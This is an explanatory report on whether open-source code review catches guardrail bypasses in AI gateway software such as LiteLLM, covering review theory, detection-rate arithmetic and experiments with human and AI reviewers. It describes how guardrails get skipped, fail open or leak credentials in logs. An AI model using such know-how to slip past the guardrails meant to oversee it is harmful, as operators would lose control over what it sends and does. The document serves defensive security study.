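# How well open-source review catches flaws in AI guardrail and gateway software

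## What AI gateways and guardrails do, and how their code is reviewed

An AI gateway is a server that passes requests between applications and AI models. It holds the model providers' keys and enforces rules on who may use which model. A guardrail is code that inspects or blocks the inputs and outputs of a model or its tools. Companies install the two together to keep personal data away from outside providers, cap spending, and stop AI agents (models that act through tools) from taking unauthorised actions. Many of these programs are open source, so anyone can read the code and comment on a proposed change.

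The makers and users of these tools often cite their open code as a reason to trust them. Outsiders can review each change, a maintainer (someone with authority over the project) approves it, and automated tests check that old faults haven't come back. Whether the trust is warranted depends on how many flaws these checks find. The flaws that matter most here are guardrail bypasses, which are flaws in the code that let a request avoid, disable or take over a guardrail.

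### One request, from key to log

LiteLLM is probably the best-known open-source gateway, and its *Life of a Request* documents the route a request takes. An application sends a question for a model together with a "virtual key", a credential that the gateway issued. The provider's real key stays on the server. The gateway looks up the virtual key, first in a memory cache and then in its database, and checks that the key is valid and within budget. If this code is wrong, a stranger can use whatever the gateway can reach. The mistake can also be outside the code that compares keys. LiteLLM's *June Townhall Updates*, from 2026, lists a repair to authentication that used to "fail open", letting requests through when the database returned an error.

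The gateway next checks whether the request is permitted. LiteLLM gives each key its own models, budget and rate limits, and a limiter counts requests against the key, the user, the team and the whole server. Mistakes in these checks can block valid requests or allow ones that should be refused. For about three hours in February 2026, LiteLLM refused valid requests for a new Anthropic model because the model had been added to one internal list but not to the one used by the permission rule. Users notice such refusals at once, but a rule that allows too much can go unnoticed for months because users have no reason to complain when they get an answer.

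The input guardrail then scans the text. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes two ways of doing this. The scan can finish before the gateway calls the model, or it can run alongside the call while the gateway holds back the answer. The second is faster, but the text has already gone to the provider by the time the guardrail flags it, so this method can't keep personal data from the provider. The typical code flaw at this step is a guardrail that does not run when it should. LiteLLM has separate code for different kinds of request, and its options for skipping certain messages work on only some of those routes. A wrong condition in one branch can send text to the model unscanned while the user still sees a normal reply.

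A guardrail can also crash or fail to reach the outside service it relies on. LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* release added a setting that lets operators allow requests to continue when this happens. Blocking requests is safer, while letting them through keeps the application running, so either choice is defensible. The behavior is a flaw when it differs from what the developers intended.

The gateway now calls the model. A router picks a deployment, retries if it fails, falls back to another group of models if necessary, and translates the request into the provider's format. Errors at this stage tend to waste money or reduce uptime. In July 2026, a change in how LiteLLM rearranged standing instructions doubled or tripled daily spending for the teams that reported it, though the answers stayed correct.

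An output guardrail scans the model's reply before it reaches the application. If the guardrail misses something it should have stopped, the application receives it. For an agent, that may be an instruction to run a tool, which is worse than unpleasant text. Replies that arrive piece by piece need separate handling, so this is another place where code can handle one case but omit a related one.

Logging is the last step, and LiteLLM does it in the background after the user has the answer. Guardrails can also run at this stage, but they can only record. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that log entries from some custom guardrails could include callers' credentials in plain text, visible to people with access to the logs. The guardrails still blocked and passed what they should have.

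### Code flaws and classifier errors

The failures above are all mistakes in code or its design that a careful reader could in principle have seen. Guardrails also fail in a way that reading the code will not reveal.

LiteLLM's *Custom Code Guardrail* includes a complete guardrail a few lines long. It blocks text containing digits in the pattern of a US social security number and allows everything else. Such a function can also alter the text, or flag it without blocking it. A reviewer can see in the code itself whether the guardrail fails to examine part of the message, runs on requests but not replies, or misses some of the ways people write the number.

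Other guardrails pass the text to a classifier, a statistical model that returns a score. LiteLLM's example settings for Presidio, an open-source detector of personal data, count a suspected credit card number as a detection only if its confidence score is at least 0.8, and an email address only if its score is at least 0.6. A reviewer can confirm that the code compares the 0.8 with the right score, but someone has to run the classifier on data to find out that it gives a particular card number 0.79. Classifiers can also block too much. LiteLLM warns that a strict filter against prompt attacks (text written to override a model's instructions) can reject the lengthy standing instructions that one desktop application sends, even when the user's own words are harmless.

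Counting misjudgements of this sort against code review would be unfair, and a low rate of them doesn't show that the surrounding code ever calls the classifier. But classifier errors and code errors can't always be separated cleanly. That desktop application ran into trouble only after LiteLLM changed its code to scan a part of the request it had previously skipped. Configuration can also leave a system unguarded even when the code is correct. A LiteLLM guardrail is off by default and runs only where a request or its key enables it, unless the operator switches it on for everyone. An operator may forget to do this, and reviewers of the public project can't see that operator's settings.

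### The projects

LiteLLM is both a Python library and a gateway server, and it gives developers one format for more than a hundred model providers. It belongs to BerriAI, whose chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Ishaan Jaffer, sign many of its security notices. Development is fast, and the company has been moving the gateway from Python to Rust one route at a time. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* show a new development version on 4 December 2026, some of whose changes came from an AI coding agent. Part of the product is commercial, and the engineer Médéric Hurier, who compared it with a rival for a customer in 2026, concluded that most of the controls a platform team needs next require a paid licence (Hurier, in *LiteLLM is the known option. agentgateway is the open one*).

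LiteLLM's flaws matter mainly because it is so widely installed. *Three's a Crowd* (March 2026), from the cloud security company Wiz, reported finding LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments. In September, Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) gave Wiz's figure as roughly a third. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) says Wiz's annual AI survey covers hundreds of thousands of environments, though Wiz calls that survey's numbers lower bounds and not a measure of global adoption. Some of the environments with LiteLLM probably have only the library, perhaps because another program pulled it in, and don't use it as a gateway. The UK Ministry of Justice does run the server, and its *AI Gateway* documentation describes two separate LiteLLM deployments, one for model requests and one for administration.

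Portkey is the other notable commercial gateway. Palo Alto Networks (2026), a large security company, completed its purchase of Portkey on 29 May 2026 and is making it the gateway for its AI security platform. Portkey also has an open-source gateway, as its competitor Tetrate notes. Tetrate and Bloomberg started Envoy AI Gateway, which adds support for AI traffic to Envoy, a widely used open-source network proxy. Envoy AI Gateway is a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body.

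The remaining four are guardrail projects. Guardrails AI, from the company of the same name, is a Python framework that runs checks called validators on a model's inputs and outputs. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers write conversation rules in its own small language. LLM Guard, from Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks bought in 2025, is a set of scanners for prompts and replies. Meta released LlamaFirewall the same year, mainly for agents. It combines a prompt-attack detector with checks on an agent's reasoning and the code it writes.

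Except for Envoy AI Gateway, each project's repository is controlled by a single company. The maintainer who approves a feature in these projects therefore usually works for the company that wants it shipped.

### From pull request to package

To repair a guardrail that skips some replies, a contributor copies the project's code, edits the copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can comment on before it is merged. The conditions in LiteLLM's *Contributing Code* are fairly typical. The contributor must sign a legal agreement, address only one problem in the pull request, and add at least one test for any change to the server. The unit tests simulate the model's answers instead of calling a real model.

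Automated checks run the unit tests first and also check formatting and data types. By June 2026, LiteLLM also required a security scan on every pull request, which combines an AI reviewer with two conventional scanning tools. The automated checks include regression tests, which fail if a change breaks behaviour that was previously established or repaired. The contributor's new test becomes a regression test once her change is merged, because it will run against everyone's later changes, but it can only protect behaviour that somebody thought to write a test for.

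Public review takes place while a pull request is open, when anyone with an account can read the change and object to it. Researchers who study the archives measure review coverage, which is the share of changed code that someone other than its author reviewed, and review participation, which is how many people took part and how much they discussed. Both can be close to zero. The public record of ishaan-jaff's *(Docs)* (2025), a pull request to LiteLLM, shows only one participant, who merged it when 8 of 36 automated checks had passed. It changed only documentation, and the other checks may have been irrelevant or unfinished, so the merge is no cause for alarm.

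This is unsurprising given how many submissions LiteLLM receives. GitHub, which hosts the project, numbers pull requests and bug reports in one sequence. LiteLLM's numbering rose from about 19,500 in January 2026 to almost 55,000 by early December, or more than a hundred new items a day.

A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, records approval when a change is merged. LiteLLM's contributor guide contains no rule on how many people must approve. A maintainer gives the same kind of approval at release, when deciding to turn the merged code into something users can install. A release pipeline then builds the package and uploads it to PyPI, the public index of Python software, and to registries of ready-made server images. LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after a supply-chain compromise in March 2026, an attack that corrupts software on its way to users. According to Dholakia's *Announcing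 CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, tests now run in isolation, releases come from a separate repository, and the pipeline no longer keeps a permanent password for uploading.

What users install can still differ from what reviewers read. In September 2026, LiteLLM's developers merged the fix for a memory fault two days before they declared a version stable, but nobody copied the fix into that version, so it was released without it. In a more serious case, LiteLLM reported that the rebuilt pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version on 21 October 2026.

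Researchers can keep reading the public code after release, which provides a kind of continuing review. When one of them finds a security flaw, the result is usually an advisory, a public notice listing the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. Most advisories have a CVE number, an identifier from a shared public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. For example, a researcher reported CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM's key-checking code, through the company's reward programme. The developers fixed it in version 1.83.7, and the advisory followed. Some LiteLLM advisories have only GitHub's own advisory number, so counting CVEs alone may understate the number of flaws. Late in 2026, LiteLLM began sending fixes for its most severe flaws to customers privately before publishing them, reasoning that a public fix shows attackers where to look. That concern is reasonable,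 but the public cannot review those fixes until they are already in use.

### Assurance, and the list nobody has

Assurance is confidence, justified by stated evidence, that software has a specific, stated property. For example, a person could try to show that no request reaches a model without passing the input guardrail, but "LiteLLM is secure" is too vague to justify. The evidence might be a record that two people reviewed the code and every test passed. The more likely the review and tests were to catch a flaw if one existed, the more confidence that record justifies.

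That likelihood is the detection rate, the share of the flaws present that a check finds. A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Let p be the chance that a change contains a flaw and d the detection rate, and assume for simplicity that reviewers raise no false alarms. After a review that finds nothing, the chance that a flaw is there is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

This illustration assumes a 10% chance (p) that the code has a flaw before review. If reviewers catch 90% of flaws, a clean review lowers that chance to about 1%. If they catch 30%, it falls only to about 7%, and the user learns very little from the approval. The public record looks the same in both cases.

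The rate d equals flaws found divided by flaws found plus flaws missed, and no project has a complete list of the flaws it missed. If reviewers caught 30 flaws and users later reported 20 more, the rate appears to be 60%. If another 50 flaws remain undiscovered, the true rate is 30%. A rate calculated only from known flaws is therefore an upper limit. Raw counts don't establish the rate either. LiteLLM patched 24 vulnerabilities in four weeks around June 2026, which is what one would expect whether the project had become good at finding flaws or had a great many of them.

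The fraction's numerator is also uncertain. When a reviewer spots a mistake before the merge, the contributor corrects it, and the only record is a comment thread. Nobody publishes an advisory because no user ever had the faulty version, so published advisories mostly cover flaws that review missed.

Researchers have two main ways around this. One is to plant flaws in code and count how many the reviewers find. The total number of planted flaws is known exactly, but the flaws are invented and the reviewers may know they are in a study. The other is to start from real flaws that came to light later and trace each one back to the change that introduced it, to see who reviewed it and what they said. This covers only the flaws found so far, and software this young still has many left to find. Late in 2026, for example, LiteLLM announced that the security firm Trail of Bits had finished reviewing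 its code, and that a series of fixes and advisories would follow over the next three to four weeks.

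## The theory that many reviewers find more flaws

The usual argument for public review comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who studied how Linus Torvalds ran the development of Linux in the 1990s. Torvalds released new versions often, at times more than one a day, and treated users as fellow developers. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), Raymond proposed that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly identify almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. He shortened this to "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named it Linus's law. Torvalds disagreed on one detail. He said that the person who finds a bug is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

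Raymond had two main reasons to think that more reviewers find more bugs. One is that people hunting for bugs hardly need to coordinate. If 100 programmers all have to talk to each other, they need 4,950 lines of communication, but 100 testers who report to one maintainer need only 100. The other is that each person follows a different path through the program with different tools, so a bug that baffles its author may be plain to a stranger. Access to the source helps too, because a user can point to the faulty line instead of only describing a symptom.

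Raymond's evidence was the success of Linux and of fetchmail, an email program that Raymond developed in the same way. If Linus's law were false, Raymond argued, a system as complex as Linux should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. This argument is fair for bugs that crash a program but much weaker for security flaws, since a program can run well for years with a flaw that ordinary use never triggers. The law was also mainly about people who run the software and notice that something is wrong. Users rarely notice when a guardrail is skipped, so somebody has to look for the flaw.

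### Wheeler's conditions

The security writer David Wheeler made a more careful case in *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO*. His best example is InterBase, Borland's database server. Some time between 1992 and 1994, Borland deliberately put a back door into it, and it stayed there for at least six years. Borland published the source code in July 2000, and outside developers found the back door that December. One success doesn't establish a detection rate, but probably no one outside Borland would have removed the back door if the code had stayed closed.

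Wheeler thought open code could become much safer than closed code over a few years if people actually review it, those people know how to write secure programs, and fixes reach users quickly. Reviewers are scarcer when a product is obscure or uses a rare programming language. They are also scarcer when the owner keeps rights that others lack, because few people want to work unpaid for someone else's company. LiteLLM is popular and uses a common language, but its commercial owner may put volunteers off. In September 2026, its developers left a memory fix out of a stable version, a small example of a fix not reaching users quickly.

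Wheeler (2008), in *Challenges for securing closed source software*, welcomed another writer's observation that these conditions also apply to closed software. Publishing the code therefore lets more people help meet the conditions but does not itself meet any of them.

### What five reviewers find

Linus's law has a simple mathematical form. Suppose n reviewers read a change independently and each has a chance p of noticing a particular flaw. (In the earlier formula, p was the chance that a change contained a flaw.) They all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

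1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, five reviewers have an 83% chance that at least one of them finds it. The optimistic case for public review is that a few mediocre reviewers do very well together.

The result depends on every flaw being equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half the flaws are of a kind nobody looks for, so p is zero for those and 0.6 for the rest. The average p is still 0.3, but five reviewers now find only about 49% of the flaws.

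| Reviewers | Every flaw has p = 0.3 | Half have p = 0, half have p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

The two cases are identical for a single reviewer, so a study that measures people one at a time and reports only the average can't distinguish them. The difference matters to a user because, if a change has a 10% chance of containing a flaw, a clean review by five people lowers that chance to about 2% in the first case and 5% in the second.

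In the second case, more reviewers of the same sort barely help, but a different sort of reviewer helps a lot. Replacing one of the five with a specialist who has a 0.6 chance of finding the neglected flaws and no chance of finding the others raises the group's detection rate from 49% to 79%. Raymond's point about varied tools therefore seems more important than his point about numbers. For guardrails, the neglected flaws probably include omissions, such as a check that a developer added for one kind of request and forgot for another, because the missing code doesn't appear in the change that reviewers read. LiteLLM's AI reviewer guarantees one reading of every pull request, but running the same model five times probably wouldn't count as five independent readings, since the runs would tend to miss the same things.

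### Why users may leave the reading to others

The n in the formula is the number of people who read the code, which can be far smaller than the number who could. Reading someone else's code is slow and dull, and everyone benefits from a repair whether or not they helped. Each user may reasonably assume that somebody else has checked the code, a problem economists call free-riding.

The volunteer's dilemma, a standard model from game theory, shows how a project can gain users without gaining reviewers. Suppose one careful reader is enough to protect everyone, each user values that protection at five times the effort of reading, and users decide whether to read without knowing what the others will do. In the symmetric equilibrium, where every user reads with the same probability and nobody gains by changing it, the chance that all the other users fail to read must equal the effort divided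 by the benefit, or 0.2. With two users, each reads with probability 0.8, and the chance that nobody reads is 4%. With 1,000 users, each reads with probability 0.0016, and the chance that nobody reads is 20%. The expected number of readers is about 1.6 in both cases, so on these assumptions a project gains no readers by becoming popular.

Real projects are probably not this bad, because users differ. A bank with thousands of employees behind a gateway has more to lose than a hobbyist, and some people enjoy finding flaws. A reward programme like LiteLLM's also offsets some of the effort of looking. The result changes too if each additional reader makes the software a little safer. In the economist Hal Varian's analysis of that case, described in Ross Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), people still do less than would be best for the group, but reliability keeps rising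 as more of them take part.

Even people who read the code may not be looking for flaws. In Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security*, John Viega observed that users of open programs mostly read the parts they want to change, and that someone adding a feature is rarely thinking about security. For a gateway, that would mean more people read the code that connects a new model provider than the code that checks keys. Viega also warned that the mere possibility of outside review can make people complacent.

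### Attackers can read the code too

Attackers can read open code just as easily as defenders can. Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

The proof uses a reliability-growth model, which predicts how a program's failure rate falls as testers find and remove bugs. Let E_i be the rate at which bug i causes failures in random tests. The chance that testers haven't yet found it after t tests is e^(−E_i t), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is E_i e^(−E_i t). For any one bug, this falls exponentially. But a large program has bugs with very different rates. After t tests, the testers have probably removed those with rates far above 1/t, while those with rates far below 1/t hardly ever cause a failure. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs with rates near 1/t. Added together, over a wide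 range of t, the contributions come to roughly

K / t,

where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Twice the testing only halves the failure rate. This fits an old rule of thumb among safety engineers, that software meant to run for 100,000 hours between failures needs at least 100,000 hours of testing.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders have already tested with the source, the attackers' success rate falls to K/(λt), so secrecy helps. If the defenders also have to test without it, their t tests find only as many bugs as t/λ tests with the source would. The failure rate after testing is then λ times higher, but the attackers search λ times more slowly, so their success rate is K/t again.

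One objection is that a closed-source company's own staff can read its code. Anderson replied that a large product has perhaps dozens of inside testers and tens of thousands of outside ones, so the outsiders soon do far more testing than the insiders did before them. That reply is less convincing for guardrails, because ordinary users who never notice a bypass contribute very little testing. On the other hand, Wheeler pointed out that attackers often don't need the source because they can reverse-engineer the compiled program, which defenders seldom try to do. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

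*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson's 2005 version of the argument, explicitly assumes that there are enough bugs to treat statistically, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that people discover them at random, and that developers fix them at once. Anderson never claimed that real open and closed systems are equally safe, and most of the interest is in how these assumptions fail.

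Developers often don't fix bugs right away. IBM used to repair mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them, and most network attacks around 2005 used flaws for which a patch already existed. Public patches can also help attackers, which is why LiteLLM sends its most severe fixes to customers first. Developers also keep adding code, and new code has had the least testing. If they add it fast enough, they cancel out everything they gain from repairs, which is a particular worry for a project that changes as quickly as LiteLLM.

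Bugs aren't always independent, either. Banks used the same kinds of security processor to protect cash machine PINs for some 20 years, and nobody published an attack on them because few outsiders were interested. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others knew where to look and soon found many more.

Some departures from the ideal favour open code. Programmers may write more carefully when they expect strangers to read their work, which would lower K. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it. Anderson took this as a sign that Linux had better code or more effective testers. This is weak evidence because the number of reported vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look.

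Anderson's most worrying example is a system with a million rare bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and should find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so they have roughly a 0.1% chance of having removed the one the attacker found. Extra reviewers help little unless they can eliminate a whole class of bugs at once.

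### Whether finding flaws uses them up

If a program's stock of flaws is nearly endless, removing a few hardly matters. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), looked for signs that the stock was running down. Rescorla took dates and affected versions from a public vulnerability database and examined four operating systems, two of them open source. None showed a statistically significant downward trend in the rate of discovery. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared in a release, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates depletion, gave a half-life of roughly three years. (Rescorla's text gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.)

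Rescorla drew a striking conclusion about publishing flaws. Let C_pub be the damage from attacks after a flaw becomes public, C_priv the damage from secret attacks before that, and r the chance that an attacker would rediscover the flaw if its finder kept quiet. Publication reduces the expected damage only if

r (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the secret attacks would do a tenth as much damage as the public ones, r has to be above 91% for publication to do more good than harm. If there are a huge number of flaws and people find them at random, r is close to zero, and publication does more harm than good. Thor Lancelot Simon replied to Rescorla on a mailing list that in practice people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla accepted that this was an open question. The answer matters because reviewers who all find the same flaws add little to each other's work, but are more likely to remove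 the flaws that attackers would have found.

Rescorla's cost argument doesn't apply to a flaw that reviewers catch before a merge, because no user has installed it yet. The doubt about whether finding flaws depletes the supply applies more widely, and better data partly answered it. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. They checked old versions of the source to find when each flaw first appeared, because databases often omit older affected versions. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.

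So the stock of flaws can shrink, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported went unreported for at least 2.6 years, in a system whose developers had already audited it extensively. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so some of the decline may reflect waning interest. This is plausible because Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla and Tomcat, two other open-source projects, moved in proportion to the number of fixes.

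Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became more secure with age, but newer code wasn't necessarily safer than older code. These results are only partly reassuring for AI gateways. At least 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged at the end of Ozment and Schechter's study, so years of repairs could accumulate in it. But a gateway's developers may replace a component before reviewers have had two or three years to find its flaws.

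### What a clean record supports

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that a record of use without known failures can't justify very strong claims about complex software. A gateway's users might cite such a record if it has handled millions of requests without a known bypass. Adding other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps somewhat but still isn't enough to justify very strong claims.

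If a guardrail fails on each request with probability f, the chance of n requests in a row without a failure is about e^(−fn). When f is 3/n, this chance is 5%, so a clean run of n requests shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million clean requests, the true rate could still be three in a million, and a company that sends ten million requests a day could have 30 failures daily. Someone who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely should expect only a 50% chance that the next million requests will also be clean.

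A bound of three in a million may be adequate for accidental failures, but it holds only if future requests resemble past ones, and attackers deliberately choose unusual requests. Someone who knows about a flaw can trigger it every time, even if ordinary traffic would trigger it only once in a trillion requests. The bound also depends on somebody noticing every failure, so a guardrail can fail regularly and still have no recorded failures.

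## Experiments that put known flaws in front of reviewers

The number of flaws a group of reviewers finds depends on how often a single reviewer notices one. Experiments can measure that rate directly because the experimenter knows which flaws reviewers should find, having either planted them or chosen code with flaws already on record.

In one such test, published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand for security flaws. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and none of the developers found them all. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may just have been a greater willingness to report flaws. Most later experiments count only correct reports, so their results can't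 be used to separate skill from that willingness.

### Reviewers with other things in mind

The hired developers knew they were looking for security flaws, but people who read pull requests are often checking for something else. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues recreated that situation by telling 146 volunteers only that the study was about improving code review. Most of the volunteers had at least three years of professional experience.

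Each volunteer reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines in a program for managing employees' holidays. The researchers had planted one of two flaws in it. In one version, text from the user went straight into a database query, a well-known mistake called SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted a quantity without checking that it was within a sensible range. Both flaws are easily fixed failures to validate input, and a reviewer could spot either from the changed lines alone.

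Of the 80 people given code with the SQL injection, 52 found it (65%). Of the 66 given code with the unchecked quantity, only 14 found it (21%). The detection rate was therefore about three times as high for the SQL injection. The researchers describe it as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds. They attribute the difference to developers having seen SQL injection in textbooks and even in cartoons, whereas reviewers had to work out for themselves how someone might abuse the quantity.

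The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 20 people found it. The other 60, or 41% of all the volunteers, never did, and 45 of them had the unchecked quantity. Eight people said they had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. (The researchers had planted that bug as well, to check that people were making an effort.)

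Extra reading time may explain some of the improvement, since everyone who looked again had been warned. It probably doesn't explain much, because none of the 70 people who missed the ordinary bug on the first reading found it on the second. Reviewers seem to have been looking for different things the second time.

At these individual detection rates, five volunteers picked at random would have a better than 99% chance of including someone who noticed the SQL injection on a first reading, but only about a 70% chance of including someone who noticed the unchecked quantity. A guardrail that fails to run on one kind of request is probably more like the unchecked quantity, because few reviewers will have seen a textbook example of it.

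Volunteers who frequently reviewed code did better, as did those who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Years of professional experience made no significant difference, much as in the 2013 experiment, so a project can't assume that a senior reviewer is good at security review.

### Asking for a security review

Reviewers may miss flaws because they are thinking about something else. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether asking them to think about security helps, using 150 volunteers randomly assigned to four groups. Everyone reviewed the same 160-line change, which handled registrations for a web service and contained two flaws: an error message that could write users' sensitive data to a log, and an outdated algorithm for protecting passwords.

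The researchers gave the first group no special instructions and asked the second to look for security problems. The third and fourth groups received the same request and a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a seven-item version tailored to this change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
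| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The request made a large difference for so little effort. The exact size of the effect is uncertain for the log flaw, because the 3% represents one person, who worked at a bank whose staff receive warnings about sensitive information in logs. The flaw is also realistic for an AI gateway. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported much the same mistake, in which some log entries could include callers' credentials.

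Neither checklist produced a statistically significant improvement over the request alone. This is surprising for the tailored checklist, which nearly pointed out the answers. But groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and a few people said they had ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing their review. Others didn't know that the algorithm was unsafe, so a reminder to check it couldn't help them.

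A maintainer could put the same request at the top of every pull request, but each volunteer saw it only once, so it is unclear whether it would still work after a reviewer had seen it many times. Braz and colleagues reported only how many people found the two flaws, so the request may also have produced more false alarms. Even among those who received it without a checklist, more than half missed the log flaw.

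### How far the volunteers resemble maintainers

In both experiments, the researchers recruited people through social media, web forums and their professional contacts, and gave five dollars to charity for each person who finished properly. Many people dropped out after opening the first page. In the 2021 experiment, 472 people opened it and 146 gave usable results. Those who stayed were probably more interested in code review than most developers, which would inflate the detection rates, but they also had nothing at stake if they missed a flaw, which would lower them.

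A more important difference is knowledge of the project. The researchers wrote new code for each experiment so that nobody would have the advantage of already knowing it. A maintainer who has spent months on a gateway may know that every new kind of request has to pass through the guardrail, and may notice at once when a change adds one that doesn't. A stranger shown only 160 lines of code couldn't notice that. Real reviewers can also question the author, run the code, and read one another's comments, while the volunteers each worked alone.

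The experiments gave reviewers an unusually easy task. The changes were short, everything reviewers needed was on one page, and the flaws came from published catalogues of common weaknesses. An experienced maintainer who was thinking about security would probably catch more of the flaws visible in the changed lines than the volunteers did. Earlier research cited by Braz and colleagues found that only about 1% of review comments on Google's Chromium browser concerned possible security flaws. The experiments provide almost no evidence on flaws that consist of missing code elsewhere in the program.

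### AI reviewers

The value of an AI reviewer like LiteLLM's also depends on its detection rate, which experimenters can measure in the same way.

An early experiment, now only of historical interest, had poor results. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested a preview version of GitHub's AI reviewer on seven sets of deliberately vulnerable code. The tool made fewer than 20 comments, most of them about spelling or minor points of style. It reviewed 1,011 files of WebGoat, a deliberately insecure program used to teach security, and left one comment, about a typing error. On another program, it made no comments in the first review and seven in the second. The test's design may partly explain the failure, since hardly anyone submits a thousand files in one pull request.

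In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each model had the change, its commit message and the rest of the code, but no access to the web or the project's history. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the eight, judged the answers and gave credit only to those that explained the actual cause of the flaw. It might have favoured its own answers, but an older Claude model judged only seven of them differently.

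The weakest model, MiniMax M3, found 32.5% of the flaws, and the strongest, Grok 4.6, found 78.1%. GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Grok. A review by Opus 5.5 took less than 90 seconds on average and cost an estimated 44 cents. The projects had merged all of these changes, so the rates show how much AI review could have added to the existing checks. They don't show that AI is better than the volunteers, who were reading different code. The figures will go out of date quickly. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, and missed four that the older model had found.

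The eight models together still missed 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight would have been about 0.05, given their individual miss rates. The models evidently missed many of the same flaws. The best four models found all but one of the flaws that the full eight found, so a project gains very little by adding weaker models to strong ones.

Two of the detailed results are discouraging for gateways. The models found nearly three-quarters of memory-safety flaws, which are errors in how a program uses its memory, but only about half of logic errors, which include most guardrail bypasses. The models also found about seven in ten flaws when the cause lay in one file, but fewer than four in ten when it was spread over five or more. A gateway's code for checking keys, routing requests and calling the guardrail may well be in different files.

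In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. It's hard to say how useful such a comment is. A maintainer might investigate and find the real flaw, or might show that the explanation was wrong and merge the change with some confidence.

The software around the model also affects detection. Anthropic's program for security reviews raised Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 percentage points on the changes it completed, but it cost roughly ten times the typical amount and produced more reports to read. OpenAI's program lowered GPT-5.6 sol's rate by 8.3 points, mainly because it more often reported nothing. As with the 30 hired developers, apparent skill may partly reflect willingness to report a problem.

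### Access rules at Airbnb

A smaller test used flaws closer to those of a gateway. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) gave three somewhat older models 40 pull requests that had introduced confirmed vulnerabilities at their employer, Airbnb. Many of the vulnerabilities were mistakes in authorisation, the rules on who may do what. GPT-5.5 found 52.5% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 17.5%. The sample is small, so these figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 is about 38% to 67%.

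Opus 4.7 did badly partly because it reported no problems on 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening a single file. Most of these were small changes, such as a new setting or a one-line change to a parameter. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri point out that such changes often introduce authorisation flaws. Sonnet 4.6 examined the code more closely, but it sometimes treated a permission check on a neighbouring function as evidence that the function under review had the same protection. A human reviewer could easily make the same mistake when a guardrail covers one kind of request but not another.

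When the researchers instead asked the models to audit whole repositories, each containing a known flaw, Sonnet found 71% of the flaws and Opus 37%. This isn't a clean comparison with the pull request reviews, because the sample was slightly different and the models received a list of files to start from. Still, the instructions probably explain part of the gap between the two tasks, since for pull requests the researchers told the models to focus on newly introduced problems and to prefer missing a theoretical issue over making noise.

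### False alarms

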